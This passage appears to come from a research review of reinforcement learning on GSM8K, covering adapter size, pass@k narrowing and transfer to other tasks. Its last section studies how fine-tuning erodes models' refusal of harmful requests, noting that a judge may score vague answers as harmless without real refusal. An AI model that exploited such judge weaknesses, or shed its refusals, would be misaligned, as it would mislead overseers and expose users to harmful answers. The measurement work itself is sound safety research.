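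The article's experiments used the base model Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen's pre-training data included material that improves its mathematics. On both GSM8K and MATH, the smallest possible LoRA did as well as training the whole model, within the noise of the runs. The MATH training used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had 3 million parameters. This shows that Qwen is not the only model that needs little capacity for this training. But 3 million parameters is far more than 13, and the experiments did not include a smaller adapter.

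The explanation for the weak supervised results is less certain. Hired writers wrote GSM8K's worked solutions in a style that differs from Qwen's own, so imitating them may hold a model back for reasons unrelated to the number of bits. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change if the model learned from its own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, with 13 trained numbers, would distinguish between the two explanations.

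### What a small update rules out

A 26-byte update holds 208 bits, which is less than one bit for each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, so it can't contain their answers. Whatever the model gained must therefore be general enough to work on many problems.

Statisticians can turn this into a guarantee. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adopts TinyLoRA for this purpose. In the simplest bound of this type, if an update takes b bits and the training set has n problems, then with probability 1 − δ the model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is lower than on the training problems by at most

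√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With b = 208, n = 7,473 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.099. A model that solves 95% of the training problems should solve at least 85% of new ones. For a LoRA with 3 million 16-bit parameters, the formula gives a limit far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the base model doesn't depend on the training problems, which is false if the developer included them in pre-training.

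The model may still have gained a new ability, even though 208 bits are enough to describe the change. A teacher who tells a pupil to read every question twice gives her very little information, but she may then solve problems she never could before. The advice can be short because the pupil can already read and calculate. Similarly, the 208 bits specify the trained model only for someone who already has the untrained one.

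The same can happen on problems with several steps. If a small change raised the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem would rise from 0.2% to 17%. A single change that made the model more careful at every step could do this without teaching it any new facts. The result would count as a new ability only if ability is defined by what a model can solve rather than by what it knows.

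The small number of reward bits is even weaker evidence that training adds no new ability. A program that learns Go by playing against itself gets one bit from each game, a win or a loss, but it can still find strategies that nobody showed it. Most of what it learns comes from its own computation. Thinking Machines Lab counts 5.3 million solutions in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Random rewards contain no information about correct answers, yet they changed how one Qwen model behaved. The number of bits limits what a model can learn about the answers, but it doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

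Because the updates were small, Qwen almost certainly did not learn many new facts or methods from GSM8K. Testing whether it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before would require many attempts per problem, both before and after training. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Kulkarni and colleagues report such a test.

### The pass@k argument

Yue and colleagues ran that test on larger updates. Their main mathematical experiments used models that Zeng and colleagues had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On all six benchmarks, the base models overtook the trained ones when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

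To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. The base model had 25 such problems, and at least one of its solutions had correct reasoning for 24 of them. For the trained model, this was true of 23 out of 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain very little of the range of GSM8K problems the base model can solve.

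They also compared which AIME 2024 problems each 7-billion-parameter model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. To check that the method can detect an added ability, they tested a model that had learned from solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It solved a larger share of problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

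Another part of the argument uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( − (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ) )

where T is the number of tokens and p(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to each one. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could plausibly have written them. This is weak evidence. It covers two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the decisive step. Suppose a solution of 500 tokens contains one clever move to which the base model gives a probability of 0.1%. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, although the base model would make the move once in a thousand tries.

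Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH and followed the scores over time.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, one attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in the single-attempt score and left the 256-attempt score almost unchanged. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by 3 points and lowered the 256-attempt score by more than 4. So the model did narrow in this run, but mainly because training continued after it had stopped improving much.

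They found that a small KL penalty left the single-attempt score about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty kept pass@64 steady in small models. The penalty is therefore not a dependable way to preserve a model's range.

### Replies to the argument

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what the fall means. Their reasoning starts from how much pass@k gains when training slightly raises the chance p of solving a problem. The gain per unit of p is

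k (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is one in eight. Standard training samples about 8 solutions per problem and usually learns from problems with at least one success. For most of those, pass@256 is already close to 100%, so further training can't raise it much. But training still makes the model's solutions more alike, so the model stops solving some of the rarely solved problems elsewhere. Standard training would therefore lower average pass@256 even if the model were also learning to solve new problems.

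The claim is slightly too strong, since a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem will sometimes solve it once in 8 attempts, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 92%. But the main experiment supports the argument. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from those problems, but here each wrong answer earned a reward of −1, so training could push the model away from its failed attempts.

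They also followed individual problems through ordinary training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance can produce such changes. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts will include a success about 40% of the time, even without training. The experiment with selected problems is better evidence because it compares averages over whole tests.

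*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* suggests why ordinary training seldom gets that far. It found that models stay so close to their original parameters during reinforcement learning that a linear approximation around those parameters predicts their outputs well. The approximation failed badly for supervised models, though two of them had been trained on large collections of long solutions, which is a much bigger change to begin with. A model that changes so little improves fastest on problems that suit what it has already learned. This account fits the nearly unchanged error signals that Bangera and Gupta found.

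The paper then trained two small instruct models on different parts of MATH. The hard part contained problems that a model rarely solved even after a first round of training. The table gives pass@128.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B: OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B: OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
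| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 | – | – | – |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on hard problems clearly did less damage than training on the full set, but there is little evidence that it improved the models overall. Qwen gained 1.1 points and 0.2 points (one problem in 500) over the untrained model, and Llama ended below its starting point on two of the three tests. Each result comes from one run. The evidence of improvement is stronger on problems that the untrained Qwen model never solved. Pass@128 on those problems rose steadily as training on hard problems continued, but the model gradually forgot easier ones, so an average over all problems hides the gain.

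*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot, as well as the final score. These problems matter in practice because repeated attempts and a good verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 system relied on, would have helped with them.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) changes the training itself by selecting problems slightly too hard for the model and adding small hints from a teacher, so that some attempts earn a reward. After this training, the model could solve a wider range of problems. This suggests that the limit depends on which problems produce a reward, and that it can move. The result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because their claim is about current methods and the hints bring in outside help.

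Most of these replies rest on MATH and harder problems, and a capable model trained on GSM8K is unlikely to repeat their results. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model's success rate was above zero but below 5%, the range they checked by hand, on only 25 GSM8K problems. For a model at that level, GSM8K consists almost entirely of the kind of easy problems that shrank the set of problems a model could solve in the primacy-bias experiments. A weaker model fails many more GSM8K problems, so training on them could still extend what it can solve, provided it succeeds often enough to receive some rewards.

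## Whether gains carry over to other tasks

Developers hope that training a model on GSM8K will also make it better at harder mathematics, and perhaps at code, science or everyday questions. Several teams have trained models on GSM8K alone, but tested them almost entirely on mathematics. Studies that tested other subjects mostly trained on harder mathematics problems, so their results apply to GSM8K only if training on easy problems has similar effects to training on hard ones.

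### From GSM8K to harder mathematics

The tasks closest to GSM8K are new problems of the same kind. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared each OLMo 2 model after supervised fine-tuning with its final version, which had also gone through preference training and then RLVR on a mixture that included GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved in one attempt.

| Model | GSM8K test | GSM1k | GSM-Symbolic |
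|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 64.9 → 81.0 | 58.0 → 74.9 | 59.5 → 76.5 |
| 32B | 75.6 → 87.6 | 69.7 → 82.4 | 67.1 → 83.4 |

The gains on the other two tests are at least as large as the gain on GSM8K, so memorised test problems can't explain them. Preference training may account for some of the improvement.

The 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 18% to 74%, but much of that gain probably has little to do with arithmetic. Its supervised version solved 69% of the problems at least once in 8 attempts, compared with 79% for a model with an 18% chance on every problem. The failures were therefore spread fairly evenly over easy and hard problems, as expected if the model often gave its answer in the wrong form.

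Training on GSM8K alone also tends to help with harder mathematics. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), researchers trained three small models with two group sizes each and compared them with their starting versions on 12 measures from other maths tests. Scores rose in 58 of the 72 comparisons, but the comparisons reuse the same models and tests, so the count is weaker evidence than 72 independent results would be. Only one model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, gained much on AIME 2026. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) also trained on GSM8K and found that average transfer to eight maths tests hardly depended on group size.

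*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) compares GSM8K with MATH as training data for GRPO. The test was the part of MATH with numerical answers.

| Model size | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on MATH levels 1–3 | Trained on MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| 1.5B | 44.6% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| 3B | 54.1% | 50.4% | 51.2% |

The two larger models did better on MATH problems after training on GSM8K than after training on MATH. On the hardest algebra problems, the 1.5B model scored 27.3% after GSM8K and 21.7% after MATH. The 0.5B model did not show this advantage, which is odd because a weak model should earn more rewards on the easier set. The paper's explanation is that very small models need training on the kind of problem they will be tested on. The choice of test favours GSM8K, where every answer is a number, but the larger models' results agree with *Echo Chamber*,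 in which small models gained at least as much on MATH-500 from GSM8K as from MATH.

### SimpleRL-Zoo

Zeng and colleagues ran GRPO on ten base models, rewarding only correct answers, and tested general knowledge, science and instruction following as well as mathematics. They describe the training data as GSM8K and MATH, but an appendix shows that only Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on GSM8K. Those three used an easy set of about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and the lowest of MATH's five difficulty levels. The other seven, including all the Qwen models, trained on MATH alone. The Qwen models in Yue and colleagues' pass@k tests therefore came from MATH training too.

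GSM8K probably makes up about 90% of the easy set, so the three models trained on that set are the closest thing to a test of GSM8K's effect outside mathematics. The table includes GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.2 → 75.0 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 28.4 → 78.5 |
| MATH-500 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 19.4 → 39.6 |
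| OlympiadBench | 2.4 → 4.1 | 3.1 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 12.6 |
| MMLU | 28.0 → 34.6 | 28.7 → 44.5 | 22.7 → 45.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 23.2 → 30.3 | 22.7 → 20.2 | 19.2 → 27.3 |
| IFEval | 13.5 → 21.8 | 16.1 → 25.1 | 11.5 → 16.3 |

MMLU covers subjects like history and law, which arithmetic problems don't teach. Before training, all three models scored close to 25%, which is what guessing earns on its four-option questions. The 8B Tülu 3 model, built on the same Llama base, scored 68.7 before its reinforcement learning began, so most likely the untrained Llama model could answer many of the questions but often failed to give its answers in a form the program could read, and the training partly fixed this. The GPQA changes could all be chance, because that test has only 198 questions.

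Zeng and colleagues also trained two models on problem sets of different difficulty. Mistral-7B did best on the easy set and broke down on the hard one, where it rarely received a reward. Qwen2.5-7B did worst on the easy set, and its solutions became shorter. Training on GSM8K therefore seems to help with other mathematics mainly while GSM8K is still hard for the model.

### Logic, science and code

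In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen models from the same SimpleRL project on more distant tasks, including logic questions about short passages (LogiQA), school science questions (ARC-c) and small programming tasks (HumanEval).

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 40.9 → 41.4 | 54.8 → 63.9 | 26.6 → 35.3 |
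| ARC-c | 80.5 → 79.5 | 79.7 → 92.2 | 59.5 → 70.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.4 → 51.0 | 53.0 → 53.0 | 44.4 → 48.5 |
| HumanEval | 79.3 → 79.8 | 79.8 → 91.4 | 64.0 → 67.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained on GPQA but stayed level on the other three tests, so Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the trained models consistently beat their base models is too strong for that model. The starting scores are also doubtful, because Zhou and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 62.9% on GSM8K, while Zeng and colleagues had measured it at 88.2%. The same test conditions may have lowered other starting scores, which would inflate the gains.

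Huan and colleagues trained their two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on problems from MATH and DeepScaleR, a collection of harder math problems. They trained one copy with GRPO and the other on long solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

| Test | Before | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
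| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

GRPO improved every score, though IFEval rose only slightly. The paper lists the GRPO copy's average on the first four tests as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

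TI = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

where the relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the starting score. By this measure, the reinforcement learning models among more than 20 published ones transferred better than the supervised ones. The index is fragile, however, because a very low starting score produces a huge relative gain. ACPBench rose by 511% with GRPO and by about as much with supervised fine-tuning, so the base model was probably failing to answer in a usable form. Calculated from the published scores, the GRPO copy's index for the first four tests is about 84 (the paper gives 79.6), and without ACPBench it is 15. The gains on GPQA and LiveCodeBench are better evidence of transfer.

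In *REASONING GYM* (2025), Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues studied transfer between narrower subjects using the library of that name, which has more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category at a time and used no GSM8K problems. Training on algebra raised the arithmetic score from 29.6% to 46.1% but lowered the score on a set of grid puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%.

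Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 22 points, even though it raised the score on a game outside the training set only from 0% to 3.3%. A skill that the model barely learned can't explain such a gain. Something more general probably changed, such as how the model sets out its answers.

Stojanovski and colleagues also tested whether training on other problems improves GSM8K scores. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than one standard error. On MATH, the Llama model gained 1.1 points and the Qwen model gained 9.7.

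Training on mathematics may help other subjects less than training on them helps mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports separate GRPO runs on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, all from Qwen3-4B-Base. MATH-500 scores rose in all four runs. Science scores rose somewhat after training on other subjects, but logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the training covered them. A higher maths score after maths training is therefore poor evidence that the model has gained a reasoning skill that will help on other tasks.

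### Law, medicine and open-ended tasks

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 published models with the models they started from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, code and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, the trained models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

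That average is weak evidence about the effect of training on mathematics, because three models that did not train on mathematics alone pull it down. One trained on finance, one on code, and one on code and mathematics, and each lost more than 20 points outside its subjects. Without these three, the average is a gain of 1.3 points, although nine of the remaining fifteen models still declined. The five models that trained only on mathematics gained an average of 1.7 points outside it, with individual changes ranging from −1.3 to +8.4.

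The published models differ in many ways besides the subject they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own training. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same GRPO settings, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. The maths problems came from a broad collection, and GSM8K was used only as a test. The maths copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It improved at code, so the losses came from the knowledge-intensive tests. The gap between mathematics and the rest widened as training continued, then levelled off.

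When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere is about 5 points for both models, and conclude that weak transfer is inherent in the training. But for someone who wants to use the model, it matters whether performance outside mathematics rises slightly or falls slightly.

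In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) also found that gains from a single training run were smaller on tasks less like the training task. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to look things up in mathematics textbooks and write proofs, a far richer task than GSM8K. Proof accuracy rose from 56.8% to 86.7% on probability and statistics, which they had kept out of the training. The model gained 1.7 and 2.3 points on two tests outside mathematics that require working through long material. Part of the gain in proof accuracy reflects better use of the textbook tool, which those two tests didn't offer.

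### What gets worse

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on maths problems helps with some other tasks and harms others, and that the pattern differs between models. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every other task.

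Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT come from different developers, but the first is also a base model and the second an instruct model, which could account for much of the contrast between them. A base model that often answers in the wrong format can gain from almost any training, while an instruct model already uses the right format and has more to lose.

On IFEval, a test of instruction following, all ten of Zeng and colleagues' models improved by 3 to 9 points, but they were base models and none started above 25%. The 8B Tülu 3 model also improved slightly, but its training included practice at following instructions. Neither result shows what happens to instruction following when an instruct model is trained on GSM8K alone, which is common in practice.

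Losses are easier to find when training includes supervised fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general conversations mixed with MetaMath, a set of rewritten GSM8K and MATH problems. The model scored 32 points higher on GSM8K than a copy trained on conversations alone, but 1.4 to 2.9 points lower on six of eight general reasoning tests. They also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had supervised training before its reinforcement learning. It scored 20 points higher than the base model on ARC-c and 13 points lower on HumanEval.

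Training can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and from the version trained on mathematics, then had a language model group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops on coding tests. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts. The base model may also be capable of these methods, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one.

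With less variety, the model often solved fewer problems over many attempts. Cheng and colleagues most commonly saw pass@1 rise while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the base model rarely solved, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Zeng and colleagues also found that Mistral-Small-24B, after training on hard MATH problems, scored at least 13 points higher than its base model on two competitions, even with 128 attempts per problem.

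### Why some gains carry over

Learning the answer format probably explains a good part of the gains that start from very low scores. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it didn't follow the required answer template. Supervised fine-tuning on other mathematical material raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The 10 points from reinforcement learning are harder to attribute to format, since the model had already learned the template.

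Longer reasoning is another possible explanation for gains on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 long solutions, mostly to maths problems. The model's score on LogiQA rose from 65.4% to 73.9%. Training instead on short versions of the same solutions, rewritten by GPT-4o, lowered the score to 59.6%. Something in the long versions, perhaps the self-checking, helped with logic questions.

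Answer length explains less of the change in scores in the reinforcement learning runs. After training, Qwen2.5-32B gained 12.5 points on ARC-c with answers about a quarter shorter, and 11.6 points on HumanEval with answers less than half as long. On GPQA, its answers grew from 469 tokens to 819, but its score stayed the same.

Training on GSM8K can lead models to write longer solutions, even though its problems are short. When DeepSeek-Math-7B was trained on Zeng and colleagues' easy set, its responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. After training, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also checked intermediate results and worked through cases three to four times as often on olympiad problems, according to GPT-4o's labels. These habits could plausibly help outside mathematics.

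Hu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that gains carry over between tasks with shared structure. Mathematics and code both have definite steps and exact answers, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides evidence for this from a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The model's pass@32 on a set of hard olympiad problems rose from 16% to 36%. The paper argues that the gain must come from operations that puzzles and mathematics share, such as trying a hypothesis and backtracking. But the supervised stage may also have taught the model to write longer solutions, which could have raised its score too.

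Cheng and colleagues turn the idea of shared structure into a mathematical model. In their account, a language model first picks a method and then carries it out. Training favours methods that work on the training problems, and the preference spreads to any new problem that the model represents in a similar way. If training continues until only the favoured methods remain, the chance of picking a method that works on the new problem becomes

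P(after) = P₀(favoured and works) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the probability before training.

Suppose a model calculates directly 50% of the time, works through cases 30% of the time, and checks for missing information 20% of the time. GSM8K problems are meant to be solvable as stated, so training on them might eliminate the third approach. If the other two kept their relative frequencies, the chance of using direct calculation on a new task where only that works would rise from 50% to 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), but the model would never check for missing information on tasks that require it.

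This would explain how the same problems can help one model and harm another, because the models start with different preferences. The formula describes an extreme that real training doesn't reach, and it assumes the model's way of representing problems stays fixed. It can also fit either a gain or a loss after the fact, so to test it, researchers would have to identify the favoured methods first and then predict which tasks will suffer.

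### Isolating GSM8K's own contribution

None of these studies separates the effect of GSM8K from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* comes closest but tests only mathematics, while Hu and colleagues test many subjects but don't train on GSM8K. A direct comparison would start from one base model and one instruct model and train several copies of each for the same number of steps:

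- on GSM8K
- on harder mathematics
- on checkable tasks with no mathematics, such as word puzzles from Reasoning Gym
- on GSM8K with a reward only for answer format

The tests should include code, law and instruction following, and the prompts for the untrained models should include solved examples that show how to answer. If the copy trained on GSM8K does better on code than the copy rewarded only for format, then rewarding correct answers helped. If it also does better than the copy trained without mathematics, the arithmetic problems themselves probably contributed.

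Researchers comparing GSM8K with harder mathematics would have to match the two sets on the number of problems and on how often a model's attempts at the same problem include both right and wrong answers. GRPO needs that mix to learn from a problem, so a model may learn more from one set simply because that set produces the mix more often.

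## Whether training on GSM8K weakens refusal of harmful requests

Developers train instruct models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken refusal even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers measure this with the harmfulness rate, the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge model marks as harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's worked solutions raised this rate by about 5 percentage points on average across eight models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to weaken refusal less, but the main evidence comes from models that differ in much more than the training method, and it may not include any run that used only GSM8K.

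### The proof that refusal survives

Cho and colleagues treat a model as choosing a path, meaning a way of answering, and then writing it out. They assume that each path *r* has a fixed chance g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. If P₀(r) is the chance that the starting model takes path *r*, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for new chances P(r) that maximise

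J(P) = Σ P(r) g(r) − β Σ P(r) log [ P(r) / P₀(r) ]

The best choice is to reweight the starting model's paths:

P\*(r) = P₀(r) exp(g(r)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ P₀(r) exp(g(r)/β)

To check this, solve the second formula for P₀(r) and put the result into the first. The rewards cancel, which leaves

J(P) = β log Z − β Σ P(r) log [ P(r) / P\*(r) ]

The first term is a constant and the sum is the KL divergence between P and P\*, so J is highest when P equals P\*. For example, if half of the starting model's solutions are correct and β is 1, each correct one gets a weight of 2.72 and accuracy rises from 50% to 73%.

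The effect on safety follows directly. With w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and with averages taken over the starting model's paths,

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

If safe paths are no more and no less likely to succeed than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If the two are related, Cho and colleagues give a limit on the change:

|change in safety| ≤ √χ², where χ² = E[ (P\*/P₀)² ] − 1

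The bound on the change in safety depends heavily on β. Suppose every path is either always right or always wrong, and the starting model is right with probability p. As β shrinks, the wrong paths disappear and each right one becomes 1/p times as likely, so χ² tends to p × (1/p)² − 1 = 1/p − 1. At p = 0.5, the bound is 1. Safety is a probability, so a bound of 1 does not rule out a model going from always refusing to never refusing.

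In this simple case, the change in safety has a tighter limit of 1 − p, because removing the wrong paths changes safety by (1 − p) times the difference in safety between right and wrong paths.

| Chance of success before training | Limit from χ² | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The small-β case is the relevant one because Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. Even at 0.001, the formula multiplies the weight of a correct path by exp(1000). Real training stops long before it reaches that optimum, so early stopping restrains the model more than the penalty does.

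### Harmful requests lie outside the proof

A more basic problem is that the formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and the prompts are maths problems. Almost any answer to a question about milk or soda is harmless, so there is nothing for the model to refuse. The table therefore doesn't limit how much training could weaken refusal of harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues suggest using a reward of zero outside the trained task. For a harmful request, g(r) is then zero for every path, w(r) is always 1, and the formula predicts no change. But this prediction assumes that the KL penalty also constrains the model on harmful requests, and in an actual run the penalty covers only the training problems. The same parameters produce the model's arithmetic and its refusals, so whether training changes refusal has to be measured.

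### Measurements after reinforcement learning

Cho and colleagues tested models on 1,418 harmful requests before and after training. The requests came from five sets, with 1,000 from BeaverTails, and each ended with an instruction to think step by step. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the harmfulness rate by 3.2 points over six comparisons, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points over two.

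The table breaks these averages down. The last column combines the published rates for the five sets, weighted by the number of requests, and reproduces both averages.

| Starting model | Further training | BeaverTails, before → after | Change over all five sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 |
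| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker data | 9.9% → 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 data | 9.9% → 50.3% | +34.3 |

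Both falls come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that already answered most of the BeaverTails requests harmfully before reinforcement learning. Without it, the average rise is 2.4 points. In the three comparisons that start from instruct models, which already tend to refuse harmful requests, the average rise is 2.3 points.

The largest fall in harmful answers may not reflect more refusals either. After training with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the share of BeaverTails answers marked harmful fell by 25 percentage points. The average score from a second judge, which grades harm from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The first judge's instructions count vague or very short answers as harmless, so the model may have given less useful answers to harmful requests without refusing more of them.

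It is also slightly unclear which model that run started from. Cho and colleagues list it under Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one table and under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in another. If it started from the instruct model, the rate on BeaverTails rose by 24 points. The maths model is much more likely, because the trained model scored 66.2% on GSM8K, close to the maths model's 65.6% and far below the instruct model's 91.4%.

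The 32-billion-parameter model shows the clearest damage. It answered 99 of the 1,000 BeaverTails requests harmfully before training and 157 after. This rise of 5.8 percentage points is about twice the 95% margin of error, but it comes from one run, and the model hardly changed on the other four sets together. The paper's statistical test could not have detected the rise because it checks only whether the average over all six comparisons increased.

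Neither of the instruct models that Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics improved much at it. The larger one went from 95.5% to 95.6% on GSM8K, and the smaller one lost a point. If better reasoning weakens refusal, this training should weaken it only slightly. The effect should be much larger in the supervised models, which rose from 13.3% on AIME 2024 to 53.3% and 60.0%.

The paper lists GSM8K as the training data in its main text but MATH in its appendix, and the copy on Amazon's website has the same mismatch. The two GRPO models in the first rows of the table came from Zeng and colleagues, who trained their Qwen models on MATH. If the appendix is right, none of the six comparisons tests GSM8K. In Tülu 3, GSM8K made up a quarter of the training prompts. The smaller model refused jailbreak prompts somewhat less often after training, but the other prompts could explain that.

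### Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K solutions

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight instruct models on GSM8K's worked solutions for three passes, using LoRA adapters. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests in ten categories. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and answers scoring 3 or more counted as harmful.

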